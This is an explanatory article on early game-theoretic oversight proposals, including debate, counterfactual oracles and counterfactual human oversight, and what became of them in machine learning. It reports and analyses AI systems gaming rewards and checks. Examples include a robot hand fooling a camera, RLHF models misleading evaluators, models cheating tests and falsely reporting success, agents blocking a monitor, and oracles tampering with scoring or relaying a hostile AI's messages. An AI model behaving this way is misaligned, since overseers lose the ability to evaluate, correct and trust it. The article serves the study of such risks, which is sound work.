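# How game-theoretic oversight proposals from early alignment research fared in machine-learning practice

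## What problem were these oversight proposals meant to solve?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably evaluate without help. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described it as making good use of limited human attention during training. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were considering the harder case of systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions.

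AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Between about 2012 and 2018, a few alignment researchers proposed doing this by designing the game that the systems play, so that its rewards would lead them to behave as intended. The overseer, the person or system whose evaluation is meant to steer the AI, could stay as limited as before. One design rewarded a question-answering system only when nobody read its answer. In others, two systems bet against each other or debated before a judge, or a critic was rewarded for finding flaws.

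### Rewarding what looks right

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times and receives a number, the reward, for each attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but for a task like a backflip, someone has to devise one. Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a formula to reward a simulated robot for backflips, and the resulting backflip was rather inelegant.

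OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the alternative, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the robot's program. The person then compares more clips, mostly pairs about which the reward model is unsure. About 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, produced a better backflip than the formula had. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues behind the post, reports that the method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment.

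The same post reports a failure in which researchers tried to train a robot hand to grasp an object. People judged its attempts through a camera, and the reward measured only their approval. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the video, so the evaluators approved. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task.

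OpenAI fixed the hand's behavior by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. OpenAI could do this because everyone involved knew what a grasp is and could see, on a second look, that the hand wasn't grasping anything. An overseer who reads a long proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics can't spot a mistake just by looking again.

Language models show the same effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three things: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and the automatic proxy for that rating used in training. They trained small models with ordinary RLHF to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program.

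Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward model, while correctness barely changed. People also accepted wrong answers more often, with the rate rising from 41% to 65% in one of the question-answering set-ups and from 30% to 48% in programming. The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and wrote tangled, faulty programs that still passed the few tests the evaluators thought to run. When the researchers trained on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The evaluators were short of time and the models were weak by present standards, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the changes.

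Two later methods change where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judges the outputs. Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022 is the best-known case, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits it with showing that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgment. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) calls RLVR the dominant way to scale up reasoning in language models.

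An automatic check can have gaps, even though persuasive wording doesn't affect it. Helff and colleagues gave models puzzles that called for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR often listed the correct label for each train instead, which passed the check without stating a rule. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) mentions programs that pass only the tests visible to the model. For many other questions, nobody can write an automatic check.

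The old problem is now most acute for those questions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus on tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that the next AI model is safe. If training rewards research that reviewers approve of, the errors that survive will be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Today's errors are often still easy to spot. Given coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to become harder to catch as the tasks become harder to verify.

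### Making honesty the best reply

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much help the overseer needs. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, like labelling a picture. They can't demonstrate others, like a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. A third kind of task has answers whose flaws are too subtle for the overseer to notice. The overseer may still recognise a flaw once somebody points it out, so one could train a second system to point out flaws.

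The second system also trains on the overseer's approval, so it too could learn to mislead. Game-theoretic proposals try to prevent this by making the two systems' rewards zero-sum, so that one's gain is the other's loss. In a simple example, an answerer gives either an honest or a misleading answer, and a checker either searches it for flaws or accepts it without searching. A judge reads what both produce and awards points. Each cell in the table gives the answerer's payoff first and the checker's second, using numbers invented for illustration.

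| | Checker searches | Checker waves it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest answer** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Misleading answer** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A misleading answer earns a point if it gets past the checker, because it impresses the judge more than an honest one would, and loses a point if the checker exposes it. An honest answer earns nothing, since the checker has nothing to find.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. One equilibrium here is an honest answerer and a checker who searches. If the answerer switches to misleading, its payoff drops from 0 to −1; if the checker stops searching, its payoff stays at 0. A misleading answerer and a checker who doesn't search are not an equilibrium, because the checker would do better to search. Even if players can choose at random, the answerer is honest in every equilibrium of this game, and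 the checker searches at least half the time. This is the result a designer hopes for, and it requires neither a formula for honesty nor a judge who can find flaws alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) applies the same standard to debate, where a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium of its game leads to correct answers on almost all questions.

The hope rests on two assumptions, and the table is enough to show how each can fail.

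One assumption is that the players reach the equilibrium. Training moves in small steps from wherever the models start, and honesty in this table is the best reply only to a checker that searches often enough. Once the answerer is honest, the checker earns 0 whether it searches or not, so the rewards do nothing to maintain its skill at searching. If that skill fades, misleading again earns the answerer more. Irving and colleagues describe this cycle as a danger for debate, and say they know of no theory that explains why self-play, in which copies of one model play all sides, should settle at optimal play. Small changes to the payoffs also matter. If the checker loses 0.2 points to the answerer each time it searches and finds nothing, no fixed pair of choices is stable, and in the only equilibrium the answerer misleads one time in eleven.

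Some more ambitious designs try to make honesty a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other player does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues that training for this is much more stable and tractable than training for a weaker kind of equilibrium, where the best reply depends in complicated ways on the opponent's strategy.

The other assumption is that the judge's errors do not determine the outcome of the game. So far the judge has recognised every flaw that the checker reported. Suppose instead that the judge dismisses 40% of real flaws and believes 30% of the flaws that the checker makes up when it finds none. Against a checker that searches for flaws, a misleading answer now earns −0.2 on average (0.6 × −1 plus 0.4 × 1), while an honest answer earns −0.3. Misleading is then the better choice whatever the checker does, so even training that worked perfectly and settled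 at the equilibrium would produce misleading answers. In general, if the judge dismisses a share *m* of real flaws and believes a share *f* of invented ones, honesty is the best reply to a searching checker only while 2*m* + *f* is below 1.

Those error rates are plausible. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted between 48% and 70% of wrong answers from models trained with RLHF. These evaluators had no checker to help them, and only experiments can show how much a checker would lower such rates. Irving and colleagues hypothesized that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

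Both assumptions are still open. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training, including that training has reached an approximate equilibrium and that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind. One obstacle they name is that a model might avoid trying certain winning arguments, so that training never reinforces them.

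### Proposals for agents that did not exist yet

Many of the early proposals appeared on personal blogs, including Paul Christiano's, and on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, without going through a journal or conference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, opened the forum to the public in March 2015. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists some posts from the forum's months of private use, including Benja Fallenstein's "Predictors that don't try to manipulate you(?)". The Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018, with a trial version in July and a full launch in October, according to the reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*. A few ideas became papers, the most prominent being *AI safety via debate*.

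The researchers behind these proposals were trying to work out how to oversee advanced AI before it was built. Christiano later told Daniel Filan that he pictured machines doing virtually all of the important cognitive work, while people "have less and less idea what's going on". MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* argues for working on formal theory because so little was known about the design of future systems that it made sense to develop concepts that did not depend on it.

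So the typical post assumed an ideal agent, one that takes whichever action has the highest expected reward. For such an agent, the first of the two assumptions holds automatically. If honesty is the best reply, the agent is honest, without a training run that could stall or cycle. Irving and colleagues worked at OpenAI and had trained models in mind, but even they could try their game in words only informally, with people as the debaters and the judge, because programs in 2018 were still far below human level at open conversation. In their one machine experiment, the players revealed single pixels of handwritten digits.

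By 2020 the question had shifted towards machine learning in practice. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks of each proposal whether we would like a model that pursued the training objective, and whether training would produce such a model. He also asks whether a developer could afford the training and whether the result would be good enough for anyone to want it, questions that could mostly be ignored in the forum posts.

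### What counts as putting a proposal into practice

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Whether that seems right depends on what counts as debate. Machine-learning papers often use the word for a setup in which several copies of a model discuss a question and then vote. This setup lacks the competition of the original game, since no copy gains by another's loss.

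It is sensible to judge what happened to a proposal by its incentive structure, meaning who earns reward, who loses it, for what, and who decides. A proposal was implemented if somebody trained models under those rewards, or ran the game by its rules with existing models, whether or not they had read the original post. It was changed if the payoffs or roles were different. For example, a critic meant to compete against the code's author no longer does so if it earns points for finding bugs the experimenters already know about. A proposal was dropped if nobody trained or ran anything of the kind, even if many papers cite it.

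Training models to play a game also provides very different evidence from running the game with finished models. When researchers instruct a finished model to argue one side before a judge, they learn something about the judge's errors but almost nothing about whether training would lead the players to be honest, because neither player has been trained on the game's reward.

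## What is a counterfactual oracle, and how was it supposed to work?

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still change the world, because people act on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a reward scheme that gives an oracle no reason to use this influence. The oracle receives a reward for accuracy only in the rare episodes in which nobody reads its answer.

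Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Xavier O'Rourke modelled a worst case in which the oracle chooses one output from a list, and at least one item on the list, *e*, would eventually lead to its release. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward outputs *e*, whatever the question. Nobody knows whether such an output exists, but a design that is safe with an oracle able to find one should also be safe with weaker systems.

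Influence is a problem even for an oracle that gains nothing from release, because some predictions come true only when somebody announces them. The forum post *Predicting perverse donors* gives an artificial but clear example. A donor has written you a cheque for £1 million, but asks you to predict the donation before handing it over, and then pays £1 less than you predict. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead pays £1 more than you predict, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The planned £1 million makes no difference to either answer. More realistically, an owner who hears that a company will make no profit next year may well close it, making the forecast correct.

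### Paying only for unread answers

Suppose the question is about some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit. The procedure is:

1. The oracle outputs a number, *o*.
2. A random device decides whether an erasure event, *E*, happens. The probability is small, and the oracle can't tell in advance.
3. Without an erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read *o*.
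4. With an erasure, nobody ever reads *o*. An automatic system stores it, waits until *F* is known, and gives a reward that depends on how close *o* came.

The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if *E* happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is the score for accuracy. The oracle has to answer before it can know whether the answer will count, so the answers people read should be as good as the hidden ones, even though they earn no reward.

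*S* must be a proper scoring rule, which Armstrong and O'Rourke define as a rule whose expected value is highest when *o* equals 𝔼(*F*), the expected value of *F*. The negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is one such rule. Its expected value is −Var(*F*) − (𝔼(*F*) − *o*)². The oracle can't change the variance, Var(*F*), and the remaining term reaches its maximum of zero when *o* = 𝔼(*F*). If a profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the average squared error is 4 for an answer of 6, 5 for an answer of 7 and 8 for an answer of 8. Penalizing the plain distance between *F* and *o* wouldn't work, because the average distance is 2 for every answer from 4 to 8.

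Any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* yields another proper scoring rule, *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*). Its expected value is the height at 𝔼(*F*) of the tangent to *g* at *o*. Because *g* is strictly convex, the tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at *o*, so the oracle maximizes its expected score by outputting *o* = 𝔼(*F*). Choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives the squared error again, apart from a term *F*² that the oracle can't influence.

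The proof that the design works starts from the fact that the reward is zero in episodes without an erasure. The expected reward is therefore the probability of *E* multiplied by 𝔼(*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*), the expected score given an erasure. When an erasure happens, nobody reads *o*, so *o* can't affect *F*, and 𝔼(*F* | *E*, *o*) = 𝔼(*F* | *E*) for every possible answer. Since *S* is proper, the best answer is *o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* when nobody reads the prediction. Sending the message *e* no longer increases the reward, because the episode is over and the reward is fixed at zero before anyone reads it.

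### Forecasts for 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke's example has 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*. If the forecast is public, investors and consumers react to it, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast.

Company 20 would make a profit of 6 without a public forecast. A public forecast of 6 raises its profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, which makes the forecast wrong. A forecaster rewarded for being right in public would look for a number *x* with *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle answers 6. That is a worse answer than 10.5 for a reader who wants to know what the company will actually earn, but it leaves out the effect of the forecast itself, which accounts for much of the 10.5.

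To test this, Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profit of any company they named, and trained it only on erased episodes. The squared error fell to zero in erased episodes. In episodes with a public forecast it levelled off above zero, as it should, because the network was predicting what would have happened without the forecast. By the rule above, these predictions are off by 30% of each company's undisturbed profit, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but hardly tests the safety claim, since a network that maps 26 inputs to 26 numbers contains no information about its readers that it could exploit.

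Paul Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward at all. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it didn't. A program that only predicts the next item in a series of observations is enough, provided that a special signal appears in the series whenever an erasure happens. The operators always ask for the best prediction as if the signal had just appeared. They can estimate how much the announcement itself matters by comparing this prediction with the one made without the signal. For company 20, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5.

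The 2017 paper also describes a simpler design, the low-bandwidth oracle. People always read its answer, but the oracle must choose from a short list of answers they believe to be harmless, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. It can still make a self-confirming prediction, but only one on the list. Even if a 5-bit message is safe, two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the operators to settle each oracle's reward before they run the next.

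### Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano arrived at a similar design by thinking about the burden of human supervision. His post *Human in counterfactual loop*, on the explanation site Arbital, proposes a compromise between a machine that acts alone and one that waits for a person's instructions. The machine would do what it predicts a person would have told it to do.

Whenever the machine needs feedback on a decision, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. On heads, it consults a person, who may take hours and reply long after the machine has acted. Either way, the machine predicts the feedback the person would give if consulted, and acts on that prediction. One person could therefore oversee thousands of machines and think about each case for longer than someone who had to approve every action. Christiano also thought a group,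 or even a whole democracy, could fill the role.

The predictor doesn't need superhuman ability, so Christiano expected good enough predictors to exist by the time AI reached broadly human level. But the machine's safety depends on how accurate its predictions are. If it understands people poorly, it will make mistakes that a real supervisor would have caught. If it understands them well, Christiano expected any remaining failure to be either a rare prediction error or something human oversight would also have let through.

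The idea won a research grant in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit then based in Boston. The institute selected 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Christiano, at the University of California, Berkeley, was among the recipients, and the institute's project page, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), gives the recommended amount as $50,000. In the project summary, he named two problems to study. The system might predict the operator wrongly, and the operator might have to oversee work "too complex for them to reason about unaided". The second is the problem of scalable oversight, which predicting the operator does not solve.

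In a follow-up on Arbital, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano played down the strangeness of the proposal. Developers who train a model on labelled examples already worry that the examples will go out of date or contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. They usually respond by labelling more examples after release and making them resemble the cases the model handles in use. Counterfactual oversight is the extreme version of this practice, in which people label a random sample of the real cases and choose the sample only after the model has handled them. If the model can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't behave differently on them. Christiano called this a formal guarantee and thought it was more than most applications would need.

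The guarantee is less reassuring when a single failure is disastrous, because random checks make the sample representative but don't prevent the failures that nobody sampled. If the chance of a check is 0.001%, an average of 100,000 failures happen for each one that a person labels.

### The same scheme in the terms of machine learning

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Wei Dai argued that Armstrong and Christiano had described the same thing, and that machine learning already had terms for it. In supervised learning, a model predicts a label for each example, and training reduces the distance between prediction and label. Supervised learning is online if training continues while the model is in use.

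| | Counterfactual oracle | Counterfactual oversight | Online supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | Forecast *o* | Predicted human feedback | Predicted label |
| **Rare random event** | Erasure | The coin comes up heads | The example enters the training data |
| **Correct answer** | The eventual value of *F* | The feedback the person gives | The label |

Dai added that whoever produces the label must not see the model's output first, a condition people usually take for granted in supervised learning. This matters for Christiano's version, because he also described the learner as "trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly". An evaluator has to look at an output to rate it, and so can be misled by it, as the people judging OpenAI's robot hand were. If the person instead writes an answer without seeing the model's, and a program measures the distance between the two,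 making the output more persuasive does not improve its score.

A counterfactual oracle's safety comes from hiding its output from whatever produces the label, and from choosing the training episodes at random after the model has answered. A forecaster trained only on old data also learns from labels that its forecasts didn't affect, but it never trains on the conditions it meets in use.

### Objections and replies

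Dai did not think the reduction made oracles safe, and called the 2017 paper's description of its designs as "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected to the assumption that the scoring system is secure. A physical computer calculates the score, and a sufficiently capable oracle might find a way to tamper with it. Keeping the oracle away from that computer is the same problem as keeping it in its box. The reply was that a program that stores a number and later subtracts it from another gives the oracle far less to attack than a human reader does.

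That reply is reasonable for profits, but less so for the questions people most wanted to ask. In 2019, Armstrong's forum post *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either kind of oracle. One entry proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum if nobody saw its answer. Scoring this prediction means measuring how similar two texts are, which the entrant suggested doing with a machine-learning model. The entrant also noticed that the oracle's output might attack that model, in which case the operators would have to fall back on a simpler measure. A simpler measure is harder to fool, but worse at detecting whether two essays make the same argument.

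The need for a checkable answer also limits the questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. In *Contest*, Armstrong proposed committing to the test in advance. Suppose a funder wants to choose which of a million safety projects to support. The funder promises that after an erasure it will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare their results. The oracle then predicts which team would most consistently do better than a random rival. If erasures happen once in a hundred questions, the funder gets 99 usable answers for each comparison it pays for.

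This greatly widens the range of questions, but somebody still has to recognise the better result at the end of the year. The oracle can save people work they could have done themselves and predict a verdict they would have reached. When that verdict is unreliable, as with the proofs and safety arguments that motivate scalable oversight, an accurate prediction of it is unreliable too. The entrant who wanted forum posts predicted also suggested asking for articles from a future newspaper, to get early warning of disasters, but added that the oracle would miss any disaster bad enough to destroy its scoring system.

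Asking for long texts from the future alarmed some commenters for a different reason. If a hostile AI took over in the world where nobody read the oracle's answer, it could write the text that the oracle had to predict. An accurate oracle would then pass the AI's message on to us, even though the oracle itself had no hostile aim. One participant concluded that people shouldn't use such oracles at all, then accepted a partial remedy for messages relayed back through a series of predictions. After an erasure, people would stop using oracles for as long as the prediction reached ahead. This wouldn't stop a message from a takeover within the period of a single prediction.

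Several oracles working at once cause a more ordinary problem, because erasing one oracle's answer leaves the others' answers visible. Suppose two firms run counterfactual oracles on the company that would make 6, and erase their answers at different times. When one firm hides its forecast, the market still reacts to the other's. If that public forecast is 6, the profit is 7.8, and the hidden oracle learns to predict 7.8. Once 7.8 is public, the profit is 8.88, which the other oracle learns to predict. The forecasts keep rising towards 10.5, the self-confirming answer that the design was meant to avoid. With independent erasures in 1% of episodes, they would settle at about 10.4.

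A commenter on Dai's post suggested that all operators share one source of random numbers, so that every oracle's answer is erased at the same time. That would work in the example, but competitors would have to coordinate and give up their forecasts together. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, later described the same problem with OpenAI and DeepMind each predicting semiconductor prices, and noted that it can also arise with a single operator. Someone whose important answer is erased will want to ask again, perhaps in different words, and the new answer then affects the outcome used to score the old one. Armstrong and O'Rourke had forbidden asking again, but the oracle's reward can't enforce a rule on the people using it.

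The last objection concerns training and applies to every proof in the 2017 paper. The proofs assume that the oracle is what researchers call myopic, meaning it maximises its reward in the current episode and is indifferent to later ones. An oracle that cared about later episodes might use a published answer to make future questions easier or to gain control of future rewards.

In the discussion of Dai's post, a commenter, Ofer, described a training method that could produce the opposite. The method replaces the model's settings with random ones after each failed episode and leaves them alone after each success. Over many episodes, it tends to keep models that arrange for their own future success, even though each update depends on only one episode. Dai replied that gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts the model's settings to reduce the error in the current episode, so it should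 discourage any behaviour that sacrifices accuracy now for an advantage later. Ofer eventually agreed that the argument doesn't apply to common training methods.

Evan Hubinger was less reassured. A model might look beyond the current episode because training finds that kind of system more naturally, and if this doesn't reduce its accuracy during training, nothing would correct it. Turner's objection raises the same difficulty. A model that tries to predict the label and one that tries to get a good score by any means behave identically until there's a chance to tamper, so they can't be told apart from the training data. Dai conceded this point and added a note to the post. Rubi and Johannes thought it plausible that many training procedures produce myopic oracles by default, but knew of no way to make that outcome more likely.

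An exchange in the contest shows that changing the oracle's payoffs may accomplish little. Hubinger had proposed an oracle for questions too hard for a person alone. After an erasure, a person would work out the answer with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle's loss would be the distance between its hidden answer and the person's. Dai worried that the oracle might shape its help to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Hubinger then tried to make the game zero-sum by subtracting the average loss on the other questions from the loss on each one, so that copies of the oracle answering different questions could not all gain by working together. But he saw that the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer being scored, so gradient descent would make exactly the same adjustments with or without it.

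## What became of counterfactual oracles in machine learning?

Machine-learning researchers took up different parts of the counterfactual oracle separately. Christiano's idea of having humans check a sample of outputs reappeared in reward-model training, and self-confirming predictions became a research topic of their own. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues adopted the idea of asking about a world in which the answer has no effect. None of these projects trained a model by erasing its answers at random.

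### Labelling a sample of behaviour

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano co-wrote, describes a basic version of sampled oversight called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. People evaluate a small fraction of a system's decisions, and the system learns the task from those evaluations and its unlabelled experience. The paper suggests starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

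A year later, Christiano and colleagues built the system that learned the backflip. It trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of clips, then uses that model to train the policy, the network that controls the robot. Each clip lasts one or two seconds, and each choice takes a person three to five seconds. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, people made 700 comparisons per task, covering at most 47 minutes of the robot's behaviour.

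If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 73% when the first clip's reward is higher by 1. People sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to 71%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the choices people made.

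Much of reinforcement learning from human preferences is counterfactual oversight. People label clips of a tiny share of the system's real behaviour after it has happened, and a reward model predicts what they would have said about the rest. The clips change as the policy changes, so the labels stay relevant. Christiano and colleagues found that updating the clips improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

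Counterfactual oversight selects cases at random, in a way the machine can't predict, whereas the 2017 system trains several reward models and requests labels for the pairs of clips on which they disagree most. This is meant to get more out of each label, although the researchers called it a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. It also gives up the statistical guarantee that random checks provide. If 300 randomly chosen checks turn up no failures, a supervisor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all cases are failures. Checks chosen by disagreement don't support that conclusion, because a mistake that all the reward models share produces no disagreement.

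Another difference is that Christiano wanted the random checks to continue for as long as the machine was in use, whereas the 2017 experiments collected labels only during training.

The biggest change is in how the system uses its predictions. A machine under counterfactual oversight predicts a person's instruction and follows it, without selecting for errors in the prediction. In the 2017 system, the policy searches for behaviour that the reward model scores highly, so it tends to find behaviour that the model overrates. People also watch the behaviour before they judge it, which is how the robot hand in front of the camera got their approval. A counterfactual oracle hides its answer from whatever produces the label, but the 2017 system has no comparable safeguard.

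Christiano and colleagues considered the stricter rule of learning only from episodes that receive human feedback, which some earlier systems had followed. They judged it infeasible for Atari games, where a good policy needs thousands of hours of play, and far too expensive even for their simplest tasks. A counterfactual oracle would face the same problem because it learns only from erased episodes. Their reward model avoids this problem by supplying a reward for every moment that nobody labels.

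### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction is performative if announcing it changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the problem a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020), using the example of loan applicants who change their behaviour in response to a credit-scoring model. They call a model performatively stable if, once people have reacted to it, no other model would do better on the resulting data. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved.

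If a forecaster retrained after every announcement about company 20, its forecasts would rise from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 and on towards 10.5, like those of the two firms' oracles that learned from each other's forecasts. Each extra unit of forecast adds 0.6 to the profit, so the gap to 10.5 shrinks by 40% in each round. If each extra unit added more than one unit of profit, the forecasts would move away from the stable value.

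In this framework 10.5 is a good answer because it is accurate once everybody has reacted to it. Armstrong and O'Rorke designed their oracle to avoid such answers. The disagreement matters most when several forecasts would each come true if announced. Rubi and Johannes give the example of an event that has an 80% chance if the oracle announces 80%, and a 30% chance if it announces 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score will announce 80%, because the outcome is then easier to predict, with an average squared error of 0.16 compared with 0.21 for 30%. An oracle that only reports its best estimate has no basis for choosing between the two.

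Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its own prediction when choosing what to predict. They think training is somewhat more likely to produce honest reporting than score-maximising, because honest reporting takes less calculation. But if an oracle learns only from historical data, which its forecasts never affected, an honest reporter and a score-maximiser do equally well, so the data can't be used to tell which one the training has produced.

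In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether training can produce a system that exploits its own influence. In their simplest test, an agent chooses in each round between a larger payoff now and a smaller one that raises the next round's payoffs. They trained it to maximize only the current payoff, so it should always take the larger one.

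With some training methods, agents passed the test by taking the immediate payoff. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many agents learn side by side and the more successful ones periodically replace the others. Agents then often gave up the immediate payoff to improve their own future, although each agent's learning rule still ignored the future. This happened because the replacement step compared results over several rounds, which favoured agents that had improved their later payoffs. Ofer had described this kind of selection in the discussion of Dai's post. Dai replied that gradient descent doesn't work that way, but developers who use it also compare finished models and keep the ones that perform best. Some agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the test even without a population.

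The remedy was to move the agents between copies of the environment, so that an agent that improved the next round usually did so for another agent. This restored the short-sighted behaviour. As with the oracle's erasure, the system can still influence the world, but its training no longer rewards it for doing so.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a related idea to language models in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards, so an agent can learn to take one step only because it makes cheating possible at the next. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful the action looks for the future. The agent therefore learns to take steps that the overseer already considers sensible.

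In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, but MONA prevented this because the later reward no longer affected how the model wrote the tests. In another experiment, an agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, monitored by a camera, but could earn more by pushing in several. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera first, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

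These experiments are small, with only two steps in the programming task, but they compare the two training rules directly. An agent trained with this method can't discover a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't see the value of its first steps. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. For example, a persuasive wrong answer can still fool an overseer who reads it before rating it.

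### From imagined erasures to a fixed dataset

The closest descendant of the counterfactual oracle is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking the system counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event would be if its answer were deleted immediately. The paper cites Armstrong and O'Rorke for the claim that this avoids self-fulfilling prophecies and tampering with rewards.

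But in this version the deletion is only assumed in the question, whereas Armstrong and O'Rorke's operators would actually erase some answers. Scientist AI has to predict what would happen from its general knowledge, and its predictions are never corrected against real outcomes. The 2025 paper also identifies a mathematical problem. The probability of *A* given *B* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *B*, so if the system is certain that its answers are never deleted, it has to divide zero by zero. Any answer is then as good as any other, and a hidden preference could determine which one it gives. Actually erasing one answer in a hundred would avoid this problem. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system check whether revealing the first copy's answer would be harmful.

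*The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues for LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, describes a different question. During training, the system would consider many possible answers and estimate how likely an event would be if it gave each one. For company 20, it would learn that announcing 6 leads to 7.8 and announcing 10.5 leads to 10.5, without being rewarded for either. The overview credits the approach to Armstrong and O'Rorke, and describes evaluating such questions accurately as an open problem.

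In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) put the main safeguard in the training process. They call training consequence-invariant if it never favours one version of the predictor over another because of the effects its published answers would have. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its initial assumptions and those data. The developers may not use the effects of its answers to adjust it or to choose between saved versions. The second restriction excludes the kind of selection that changed the agents' behaviour in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. The developers may, however, add any effects they later observe to the data for a new training run.

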